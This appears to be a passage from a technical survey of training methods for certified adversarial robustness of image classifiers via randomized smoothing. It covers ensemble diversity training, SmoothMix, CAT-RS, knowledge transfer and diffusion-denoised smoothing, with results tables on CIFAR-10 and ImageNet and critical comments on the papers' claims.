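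Horváth and colleagues did not compare their results with those of SWEEN because, in their view, its evaluation lacks high-confidence certificates for individual inputs. However, Liu and colleagues state that they certified the averaged network with Cohen and colleagues' standard procedure, which would provide the usual guarantee.

### Training networks to differ

The variance formula also suggests training the networks so that their margins are less correlated. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) reach a similar idea from the geometry of the margin in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, and call their method diversity-regularized training (DRT).

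Let m_j(x) be the amount by which network j's softmax value for the true class exceeds its value for another class. Moving the input by a distance r lowers the average margin by at most about r times the length of its gradient. For equal weights, Yang and colleagues prove that the ensemble keeps its answer within distance r if, for every other class,

‖average of ∇m_j(x)‖ ≤ (average of m_j(x))/r − βr

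The constant β limits how fast the gradients can change. A matching condition with +βr in place of −βr is necessary for robustness. A large average margin helps, and so do gradients that point in different directions, because they partly cancel. For example, the average of two perpendicular gradients of length 1 has length 0.71.

This is closely related to variance reduction. If a margin is roughly linear near x, noise changes it by a normally distributed amount whose standard deviation is σ times the length of the gradient. The correlation between two networks' changes is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. In the earlier example, each network has a gradient of length 2, and a correlation of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. The average of five such gradients has length 1.55, so a margin of 1 falls to zero at a distance of 1/1.55 = 0.65, the same radius as before. The measured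 correlation of 0.82 would correspond to an angle of about 35 degrees, so training has room to increase the angle.

Yang and colleagues' theorem is weaker than their description of diverse gradients and large margins as both sufficient and necessary. Its condition limits only the length of the average gradient, which can be short even if all the networks' gradients point the same way, as long as each is short. The guarantee also weakens quickly with distance. For the soft smoothed classifier, β is 2/σ², and since a softmax margin is at most 1, the sufficient condition can never hold beyond a radius of about 0.71σ. Most of the reported improvement from DRT is at larger radii, so the theorem motivates the method but does not explain its results.

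DRT adds two terms to the usual loss for each pair of networks that both classify a noisy copy correctly. It measures each network's margin against that network's own runner-up class.

- The gradient diversity term is ‖∇m_i + ∇m_j‖. For two gradients of length 1, it is 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.
- The confidence margin term is −(m_i + m_j), which rewards large margins.

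The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for one network, a plain average of three, and an average of three trained with DRT.

| Training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian, three | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian with DRT, three | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
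| SmoothAdv, one network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SmoothAdv, three | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| SmoothAdv with DRT, three | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

Yang and colleagues call the gains from plain averaging negligible, usually below two points. This is true on MNIST and for many entries on ImageNet, but their table shows a gain of six points on CIFAR-10 for Gaussian training at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Horváth and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report similar results.

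DRT helps most at large radii, where it nearly doubles the certified accuracy of the Gaussian-trained ensemble. But each value in the table is the best over several noise levels, and for DRT also over several weights on the two terms, so a single ensemble may not achieve all the values in a row. On MNIST, DRT raised certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 13% to 29%. The Gaussian-trained ensembles that came close to 29% had about 91% clean accuracy, compared with 96% for plain averaging at the same noise level.

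On ImageNet, the trade-off appears even in the best values. With Gaussian training, DRT lowered clean accuracy from 58.2% to 52.2% and raised certified accuracy at radius 3.0 from 14.4% to 18.4%. Plain averaging did not lower clean accuracy there.

It is also unclear how much of DRT's improvement comes from diversity. The gradient term gets smaller when two gradients diverge, but also when both get shorter, and the margin term rewards each network separately. Shorter gradients and larger margins could both make a single network more robust. Yang and colleagues tested DRT with one term removed and found that both terms helped and that the gradient term mattered more at large radii, but these tests do not separate the effect of the gradients' direction from that of their length.

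## Treating easy and hard inputs differently in training (2021–2024)

Gaussian training, SmoothAdv and consistency regularization apply the same loss to every training image, although the images differ in difficulty. At σ = 0.5, a network can learn to label nearly every noisy copy of some images correctly, while on others the noise hides the detail that identifies the class. A loss that pushes the network to make the same prediction on all noisy copies of every image uses part of the network's capacity on images that will never be certified. It may also leave other images with a much smaller certified radius than they could have.

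SmoothAdv uses the same attack radius ε for every image, which can be too small for easy images and too large for hard ones. If an image's certified radius already exceeds ε, no point within ε of it can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, so the attack can achieve little. Around a hard image, some points within ε may look like another class, but SmoothAdv still trains the network to give them the original label.

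### SmoothMix: correcting overconfidence near an image

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) argues that an image's radius is often small because a nearby point of another class has a needlessly large one. Certified balls of different classes cannot overlap, so the radii of two such points add up to at most the distance between them. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier assigns a wrong class to 95% of the noisy copies of a point at distance 1 from the image. That point has a radius of 0.82, which leaves at most 0.18 for the image. If the share were only 60%, the image's radius could be as large as 0.87.

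Smoothed classifiers are often highly confident in the wrong class at adversarial points. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the true class got an average of 66% of the votes on clean test images, while the leading wrong class got 82% at adversarial points within distance 5. Some of these points look like real members of another class, but others have only lost the features of their original class, so high confidence in another class is unjustified for them.

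SmoothMix finds these points and lowers the network's confidence on the way to them. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors, and average the network's softmax outputs on the m noisy copies of the image x. Call this average F̂(x).
2. Starting from x, take T steps of length α in the direction that most lowers the average softmax value of the true class. No ball limits the search. Call the end point x̃.
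3. Draw a mixing ratio t at random between 0 and ½, and form the mixed image (1 − t)x + t·x̃.
4. Give the mixed image the label (1 − t)F̂(x) + t·(1/C), where C is the number of classes. The second part is the uniform label, which treats all classes as equally likely.
5. Add noise to both images. Minimize the usual cross-entropy on x plus η times the cross-entropy between the mixed image's label and the network's output on it.

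With ten classes and t = 0.5, an easy image with an average softmax value of 0.98 for the true class gives the mixed image a target of 0.54 for that class. A hard image with an average of 0.3 gives a target of 0.20. The target depends on how well the network already classifies the image, whereas SmoothAdv trains the network toward full confidence in the true class at every attacked point.

The mixing ratio is capped at ½ because x̃ may look like another class, in which case a uniform label would be wrong. The search is also bounded, although its description suggests otherwise, because T steps of length α can go no farther than αT. On CIFAR-10, Jeong, Park and colleagues set αT to 8σ, so the mixed images lie at most 4σ from the original, just beyond the 3.8σ that sampling can certify.

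An optional variant computes the ordinary cross-entropy term on the point reached after one attack step instead of the clean image, keeping the true label. This adds a form of SmoothAdv with little extra computation, because the search has already computed the point, but it usually lowers clean accuracy.

Ablations on MNIST at σ = 1 support the long search. The ACR rose from 1.723 with a distance limit of 2 to 1.751 with a limit of 4, 1.778 with a limit of 6 and 1.789 with no limit. Gaussian training gave 1.620. The number of steps had little effect as long as αT stayed the same. Raising η from 1 to 16 lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 92.9% and raised certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 24.1% to 29.6%. It did not cause the sudden collapse that consistency regularization showed at high weights.

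### CAT-RS: a different loss for each level of confidence

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) explicitly separates easy and hard images. Its method, CAT-RS, runs the network on m = 4 noisy copies of each training image and estimates p_A by p̂, the share it classifies correctly. It then combines two losses.

The bottom-K loss is meant for images with low confidence. Some of their noisy copies may be impossible to classify without memorizing the noise, and training on these could harm the classifier elsewhere. CAT-RS therefore keeps only the K copies with the smallest cross-entropy, sums their losses and divides by m. It draws K from a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability p̂, which approximates the distribution of the number of correct copies if p_A stayed the same. K is at least 1, so the network still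 learns from images it gets entirely wrong early in training.

The worst-case loss is for images with high confidence, where the difficulty is that errors are too rare to learn from. In 150 passes with four copies each, the network sees 600 noisy copies of an image. If p_A is 0.999, fewer than one of them is misclassified on average, although raising p_A further would still enlarge the radius. CAT-RS therefore searches for harder noise. It shifts each of the four noise vectors by up to ε = 1 to make the network's output differ as much as possible from a target ŷ, and trains only on the worst of the four results:

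L_high = maxᵢ max KL(ŷ ‖ F(x + δᵢ*)), with ‖δᵢ* − δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

SmoothAdv searches for one perturbation of the image that lowers the average probability of the correct class over all noisy copies. CAT-RS attacks each noisy copy separately and does not require a soft approximation of the smoothed classifier. It also rescales the altered noise to keep its original mean and standard deviation.

For each CIFAR-10 training image, the target ŷ gives the share of 10,000 noisy copies that another network assigns to each class. Jeong, Kim and Shin trained that network beforehand with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. An image that is ambiguous under noise therefore gets a less confident target.

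The complete loss is the bottom-K loss, plus λ times the worst-case loss. The second term is included only when K equals m, which always happens if all four copies are correct. The probability is 0.75⁴, or 32%, if three are correct, and 6% if two are.

### One hard and one easy image

In a two-class example, the true class of a hard image gets softmax values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the four copies. The cross-entropies are 0.22, 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, averaging 1.06, and the two misclassified copies contribute 83% of the total. Half the copies are classified correctly, so p̂ is 0.5. If K is 2, its most likely value, CAT-RS trains only on the two correct copies, and the loss is (0.22 + 0.51)/4 = 0.18. The copy with a value of 0.3 enters the loss in 31% of draws of K, and the copy with a value of 0.1 in 6%.

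An easy image might have the values 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. All four copies are correct, so K is 4 and the bottom-K loss is the ordinary average loss over the four, 0.05. Suppose the search for harder noise lowers the values to 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.55, and the target ŷ gives the true class 0.95. The third copy is then the worst, with a KL divergence of 0.95 log(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.60) = 0.70. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.75, about 16 times the loss without the worst-case term.

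### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on the full CIFAR-10 test set. A dash marks a radius too large for sampling to certify at that σ.

| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 25.1 | – | – | 0.424 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 67.6 | 58.1 | 46.7 | – | – | 0.552 |
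| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.9 | 57.9 | 46.7 | – | – | 0.553 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | 74.2 | 66.1 | 57.4 | 47.7 | – | – | 0.548 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | – | – | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0.525 |
| 0.50 | Consistency | 64.3 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0.720 |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 65.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 0.715 |
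| 0.50 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | 61.8 | 55.9 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0.737 |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.757 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 47.2 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 0.542 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 46.3 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 0.756 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 47.1 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.9 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 0.725 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | 45.1 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 0.773 |
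| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 0.815 |

Without the one-step variant, SmoothMix has clean accuracy close to Gaussian training but no clear advantage over consistency regularization. The variant has a higher ACR at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, with all of the gain coming from larger radii. At σ = 0.5, it certifies fewer images than consistency regularization at every radius up to 0.5.

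CAT-RS has the highest ACR in the table at each noise level. At σ = 0.25, it has higher certified accuracy than consistency regularization at every radius. At higher noise levels, it gains certified accuracy at large radii but loses clean accuracy, which is 3.4 points below Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 and 4.0 points below at σ = 1. Over five runs at σ = 0.5, its mean ACR was 0.753 (standard deviation 0.003), compared with 0.736 (0.006) for SmoothMix, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

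The comparison at σ = 1 depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Jeong, Park and colleagues list an ACR of 0.660 for SmoothAdv, from a network with an attack radius of 1. SmoothAdv networks with a larger attack radius reach about 0.79, which is higher than either version of SmoothMix. Jeong and Shin had already obtained 0.816 by adding their consistency penalty to SmoothAdv, so CAT-RS, at 0.815, did not improve on earlier results at that noise level.

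On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, the differences are smaller:

| | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | SmoothMix, one-step variant | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.875 | 1.040 | 1.047 | 1.071 |
| Radius 0 | 44% | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Radius 0.5 | 38% | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Radius 1.0 | 33% | 34% | 34% | 35% |
| Radius 1.5 | 26% | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Radius 2.0 | 19% | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| Radius 2.5 | 15% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
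| Radius 3.0 | 12% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Radius 3.5 | 9% | 15% | 17% | 17% |

Here CAT-RS matches the clean accuracy of Gaussian training, four points above SmoothAdv and SmoothMix. It leads them by only one point, or five images, at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, and from 2.0 on it never beats the better of the two. The ImageNet version also draws K from the target ŷ instead of p̂, because early in training a network with 1,000 classes misclassifies almost every copy. At σ = 0.5, SmoothMix had an ACR of 0.846, compared with 0.825 for SmoothAdv, and its clean accuracy was two points below that of Gaussian training.

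Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and more hard images, give some support for treating easy and hard images differently. At σ = 0.5, consistency regularization lowered clean accuracy from 36.5% to 24.3% and barely raised the ACR, from 0.259 to 0.275. CAT-RS reached an ACR of 0.368 with 35.8% clean accuracy. Jeong, Kim and Shin used the CIFAR-10 settings for both methods, so a lower weight might have helped consistency regularization. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.25 on images with fog, blur and other common corruptions. CAT-RS classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 68.8% for MACER and 64.4% for Gaussian training.

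These gains require more training time. On one graphics card, training on CIFAR-10 took 25.3 hours with CAT-RS, 12.5 with SmoothMix using two noise samples, and 8.7 with consistency regularization. If the 25.3 hours exclude computing the targets ŷ, the full training time is much longer, because running a network on 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images takes about 21 hours at the certification speed Cohen and colleagues report.

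### How much the separation of images contributes

Jeong, Kim and Shin tested the parts of CAT-RS with a 20-layer network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent.

| Loss | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.523 | 66.2 | 42.9 | 7.9 |
| Bottom-K only | 0.508 | 67.0 | 41.9 | 7.6 |
| Worst-case only, on all images | 0.685 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
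| Gaussian + worst-case on all images | 0.694 | 62.4 | 48.1 | 22.5 |
| Bottom-K + worst-case on all images | 0.706 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 23.6 |
| CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 25.3 |

Adding the worst-case loss to Gaussian training, without distinguishing easy from hard images, gives 91% of the ACR gain. The two parts that depend on confidence add only 0.016 to ACR and lower clean accuracy from 62.4% to 57.7%, even though Jeong, Kim and Shin designed them to protect accuracy on hard images.

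A likely reason is that CAT-RS largely stops correcting errors on hard images too early. It drops the misclassified copies and withholds the worst-case loss, which leaves little in the loss to turn a wrong majority into a right one. A low p̂ may mean that the noise has destroyed the image or that the network has not learned it yet, and one cannot distinguish the two from four copies. Sun and colleagues later found that methods of this kind sacrifice hard inputs.

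The details of the worst-case loss matter about as much as the separation. Replacing the maximum over the four copies with their average lowered the ACR from 0.710 to 0.694. Using the true label as the target gave 0.701, and using the network's own average output gave 0.694, so the separately trained network helps slightly.

### A learned penalty instead of a fixed attack radius

Wang, Zhou and Liu (2024), in *DRF*, let the attack distance vary between images in a different way. They keep the losses of SmoothAdv and consistency regularization but replace the ball of radius ε with a penalty on distance. For each image, the attack maximizes

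−log E[F_y(x′ + δ)] − w‖x′ − x‖

where the weight w is the same for all images and changes during training. If the attacked images in a batch lie farther than ε from the originals on average, w rises, and if they lie closer, it falls. With ε = 1 and an average distance of 1.2, a learning rate of 0.02 raises w by 0.004. The value ε therefore controls only the average. One image may move by 0.4 and another by 1.6, depending on how much loss the attack gains from each additional bit of distance.

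The objective comes from distributional robustness, which is robustness to the worst shift of the whole data distribution within a given average distance, instead of the worst shift of each image. Wang and colleagues prove that the distributional problem and the penalized one have the same value for smoothed losses.

The gains are small. On MNIST at σ = 1, the penalty raised the ACR of SmoothAdv from 1.776 to 1.788, and that of SmoothAdv with the consistency penalty from 1.818 to 1.824. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points in both cases. Wang and colleagues call the results a new record. They list SmoothMix at 1.786, but Jeong, Park and colleagues had reported 1.823 for it with a higher weight η and the one-step variant. Jeong, Kim and Shin reported 1.831 for CAT-RS.

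### Learning from a network that is already robust

A trained network's softmax outputs on noisy copies also show which images are easy and which are hard. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) uses these outputs as training targets, mainly to save time. Its method, certified robustness transfer (CRT), trains a new network, the student, to copy a robust base classifier, the teacher. Each step adds noise to an image, runs both networks on the same noisy copy, and minimizes the L2 distance between their softmax outputs. The loss does not use the true label, and the method needs no attack.

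Their theoretical justification is weak. They show that the student's average softmax value for the true class is at least the negative of the amount by which the teacher's average exceeds it. If the student matches the teacher perfectly, this guarantees only a value of at least zero. A more useful bound follows directly from the loss. The two averages cannot differ by more than the average L2 distance between the outputs, so if the teacher's average is 0.90 and the distance is 0.05, the student's average is at least 0.85.

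For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the teacher was a 110-layer residual network trained with SmoothMix that had an ACR of 0.550. The table compares three students to networks of the same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix.

| Architecture | ACR, direct | ACR, CRT | Clean accuracy, direct | Clean accuracy, CRT | Hours, direct | Hours, CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 0.516 | 0.558 | 76.0% | 77.6% | 45.2 | 4.8 |
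| DLA | 0.551 | 0.554 | 77.7% | 77.3% | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| RegNetX | 0.538 | 0.564 | 76.5% | 77.9% | 15.4 | 3.4 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues report an average eightfold speedup, and training a student takes only 5% to 13% longer than Gaussian training. Training the teacher took 19 hours, which brought the total for the three students to 31 hours instead of 96. Part of the ACR advantage comes from a different training schedule. With the students' schedule, direct SmoothMix training reached ACRs of 0.528, 0.559 and 0.547, so DLA did slightly better without a teacher.

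When no robust network is available, a small one can be trained to serve as the teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a 20-layer network with SmoothMix and transferred its robustness to a 110-layer one. The two runs together took 10.1 hours, compared with 19.0 for training the larger network directly, and the ACR was 0.540 instead of 0.550.

This shortcut failed on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, ResNet-50 students learned from 18-layer teachers and ended up at about the teachers' level, far below what direct training achieved:

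| Teacher's training | Teacher's ACR | Student's ACR | ResNet-50 trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that CRT remains effective on ImageNet because the students match their teachers. But Jeong and Shin measured an ACR of 0.733 for a ResNet-50 with plain Gaussian training at this noise level, so all three students did worse than the simplest baseline. A stronger teacher narrowed the gap, but a RegNetX student trained from a ResNet-50 teacher at 0.799 still reached only 0.788, compared with 0.877 when trained directly. Transfer therefore suits a practitioner who already has a good robust network and wants similar robustness in a new architecture, but on ImageNet it loses most of the gain that a better architecture could bring.

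## Pre-trained networks and whether noise training is still needed (2019–2026)

Most of the methods described so far train the base classifier from scratch on a single dataset. Researchers have also used pre-trained networks and images from other sources, at first to improve noise training and later to avoid it.

### Extra images

In 2019, Salman and colleagues tried two sources of extra images with SmoothAdv. For the first, they pre-trained a ResNet-110 with SmoothAdv on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then replaced its 1,000-class output layer with a ten-class one and trained it for 30 more passes on CIFAR-10. For the second, called self-training, they added 500,000 unlabeled images to the CIFAR-10 training set, using an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's predictions as labels. The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of the best network at each radius.

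| Radius | SmoothAdv | With pre-training | With self-training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 38 | 40 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 |

Either source adds seven points at radius 0.25 but at most two at radius 1.0 and above. This is probably because extra images mainly reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, and Gao and colleagues found that this gap narrows as the noise grows. Large radii need heavy noise, and more images cannot restore the detail that the noise hides. This would also explain why using both sources does no better than using one, since either could close most of the gap alone.

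### Removing the noise before classifying

A denoiser is a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. If the estimate is good, an ordinary classifier can label it without noise training. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of a pre-trained classifier and smoothed the combination. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including this combination. With denoisers trained for the purpose, they certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian training.

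Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise, and they train on mixtures of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where x is a clean image and the step t sets the amount of noise. Smoothing instead adds noise of standard deviation σ to x, so the method finds the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t to match the training mixture. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, and the classifier labels the estimate.

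The σ in this formula is for pixel values between −1 and 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, and α_t is one half. Generating an image normally takes hundreds of passes, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after one pass than after more. They suggest that further passes can only destroy information about the original image, because each adds a little fresh noise.

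The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The last column gives the best earlier result they list from networks trained for noise.

| Radius | Custom denoiser | Diffusion model | Trained for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.0 | 71.1 | 57.0 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 54.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| 2.0 | – | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| 3.0 | – | 13.1 | 23.4 |

Carlini and colleagues say their method beats every earlier defense up to radius 2, but in their own table the ensembles of Yang and colleagues are slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25 and 32.1% at radius 1.0. They list SmoothAdv with extra data at 74.9% at radius 0.25, but the original SmoothAdv paper reports 80%. By that figure, noise training with extra images was still ahead at 0.25, and it was also ahead at 0.75 and 1.0.

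Much of the success at small radii comes from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a 305-million-parameter network on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with an ordinary ResNet-110 behind the diffusion model. Certified accuracy at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 61%, 45%, 31% and 23%, almost the same as with Gaussian training and no denoiser. With equal classifiers, the denoiser replaced noise training of the classifier but did not improve on it. The diffusion model was itself trained on noisy images, so the method still used noise training, but in the denoiser instead of the classifier.

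### Training the classifier for the denoiser's errors

A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it. If ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̂ is the estimate, the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The denoiser's error grows with σ, and the classifier was not trained on images with this kind of error. A simple remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on noisy images that have passed through the denoiser. On CIFAR-10, this raised Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy from 76.7% to 79.3% at radius 0.25 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0.

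The 2025 paper on covariate shift, its term for this mismatch, goes further and searches for noise that the denoiser handles badly. For each training image, the method draws noise ε, moves every coordinate of ε by 0.1 in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains the classifier on the denoised result. The diffusion model stays fixed, but each step computes a gradient through it.

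The method is closer to earlier work than the paper suggests. Shifting the noise by Δ produces the same noisy image as shifting the clean image by σΔ, so the method is nearly the same as SmoothAdv with one noise sample and one attack step, applied to the denoiser and classifier together. Its gains may come from ordinary adversarial training as much as from specifically targeting the denoiser's errors.

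The next table shows certified accuracy in percent for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The first two rows repeat earlier results on the full test set, and the others come from 500 images with 10,000 noisy copies each.

| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no denoiser | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| CAT-RS, no denoiser | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
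| Denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62.0 | 51.6 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 9.0 |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned on random noise | 72.8 | 65.6 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned on worst-case noise | 75.2 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 32.0 |

At radius 1.0, fine-tuning on random noise accounts for 20 of the 24 points gained in certified accuracy, and searching for worst-case noise adds the other four, or 19 images. A denoiser combined with a classifier trained for it does better than either alone. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 54% to 59% with random noise and to 64% with worst-case noise, but this test used only 100 images.

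The paper's average certified radii (ACRs) are not comparable with those in other papers. Its ImageNet ACR of 1.367 at σ = 0.5 is about 0.3 larger than the area under its own certified-accuracy curve. The two numbers agree if the paper averaged over only the correctly classified images. The usual definition counts the other images as 0, which gives an ACR of about 1.08.

Fine-tuning has another problem when the denoiser returns a convincing picture of the wrong class. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls these hallucinated images and argues that training on them with the original label harms the classifier. Its method, FT-CADIS, makes several denoised copies of each image and trains only on those that the classifier currently labels correctly. If the classifier labels none correctly, the method keeps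 the copy with the highest score for the true class. If it labels all of them correctly, the method also trains on an adversarially altered copy.

This adapts CAT-RS, which may drop noisy copies that the network hasn't learned yet. A pre-trained classifier already recognizes most clean images, so its disagreement with the label is better evidence that the denoiser has changed the class. Jang and colleagues updated only about 1% of the classifier's parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to 39.4%, from Carlini and colleagues' 29.5%. Denoising had been weak at large radii, but this result was well above the 30.4% from the best noise-trained ensemble in the earlier comparison.

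### Denoising without producing an image

Lei and colleagues returned to a single network that classifies noisy images directly. Their robust representation consistency model (rRCM) is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It takes the noise level as an additional input.

The first stage of training uses no labels. For each image x in a batch, the program draws one noise vector ε and forms two versions, x + t₁ε and x + t₂ε, at neighboring noise levels. The network turns each version into a representation, a list of numbers that describes the image. The loss for image i is

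−log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the representation of image i at one noise level and that of image j at the other, and τ is 0.2. Suppose a batch has four images, and image i has a similarity of 0.1 with each of the other three. The loss for image i is 0.05 if its two versions have a similarity of 0.9, and 0.74 if they have a similarity of 0.3. To lower the loss, the network has to produce representations that distinguish each image from the others despite the noise.

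The noise levels run from almost zero to 80, so the neighboring pairs form a chain from heavy noise to the clean image. A second loss of the same form compares differently cropped and recolored versions of clean images. Without this second loss, the network tends to learn trivial representations.

This stage alone makes the network considerably more resistant to noise. Lei and colleagues froze a pre-trained CIFAR-10 network and trained a linear output layer on clean images only. Test accuracy was 88% without noise, 66% at σ = 0.5 and 51% at σ = 1. They attribute the decline to a limit of the method, which gives both versions in a training pair the same noise vector, whereas certification draws a new one for every copy. Copies with different noise resemble the original less as the noise grows.

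The second stage trains the network with labels and the consistency regularization loss, separately for each σ. In early experiments, Lei and colleagues had trouble training a vision transformer from scratch with that loss, but training converged smoothly when the transformer was pre-trained first.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The smaller rRCM has 90 million parameters and the deeper one has 177 million.

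| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, as first reported | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Diffusion denoising, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| rRCM, smaller | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 |
| rRCM, deeper | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |

Lei and colleagues report that rRCM beats denoising at every radius, but this holds only against their own rerun of denoising, which used a classifier the size of the smaller rRCM. Compared with the original denoising results, the deeper rRCM does worse at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and better at 1.5 and 2.0. At radius 2.0, it is still below the 39.4% that Jang and colleagues reached with a fine-tuned classifier.

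rRCM's clearest advantage is speed. With 10,000 noisy copies, the smaller rRCM certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for diffusion denoising on the same kind of graphics card. On CIFAR-10, it took 16 seconds, compared with 52 for diffusion denoising, and certified 73.4% of images at radius 0.25 and 39.2% at radius 1.0.

The CIFAR-10 result at radius 1.0 came from a network fine-tuned at σ = 1 and smoothed at σ = 0.5. The network fine-tuned at σ = 0.5 reached only 36.4%. Cohen and colleagues had found that training and smoothing at different noise levels lowered certified accuracy, so pre-training across many noise levels may make it less important to match the two.

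### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose to dispense with both noise training and denoising. Their 2026 method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, takes an ordinary classifier and calculates approximately how it would respond to noise:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last layer of features changes with each pixel.
2. Assume that the features change in a straight line as noise moves the image. The class scores then have an approximately normal distribution, centered on the scores of the clean image.
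3. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities that sum to one.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put a lower confidence bound on that frequency into the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

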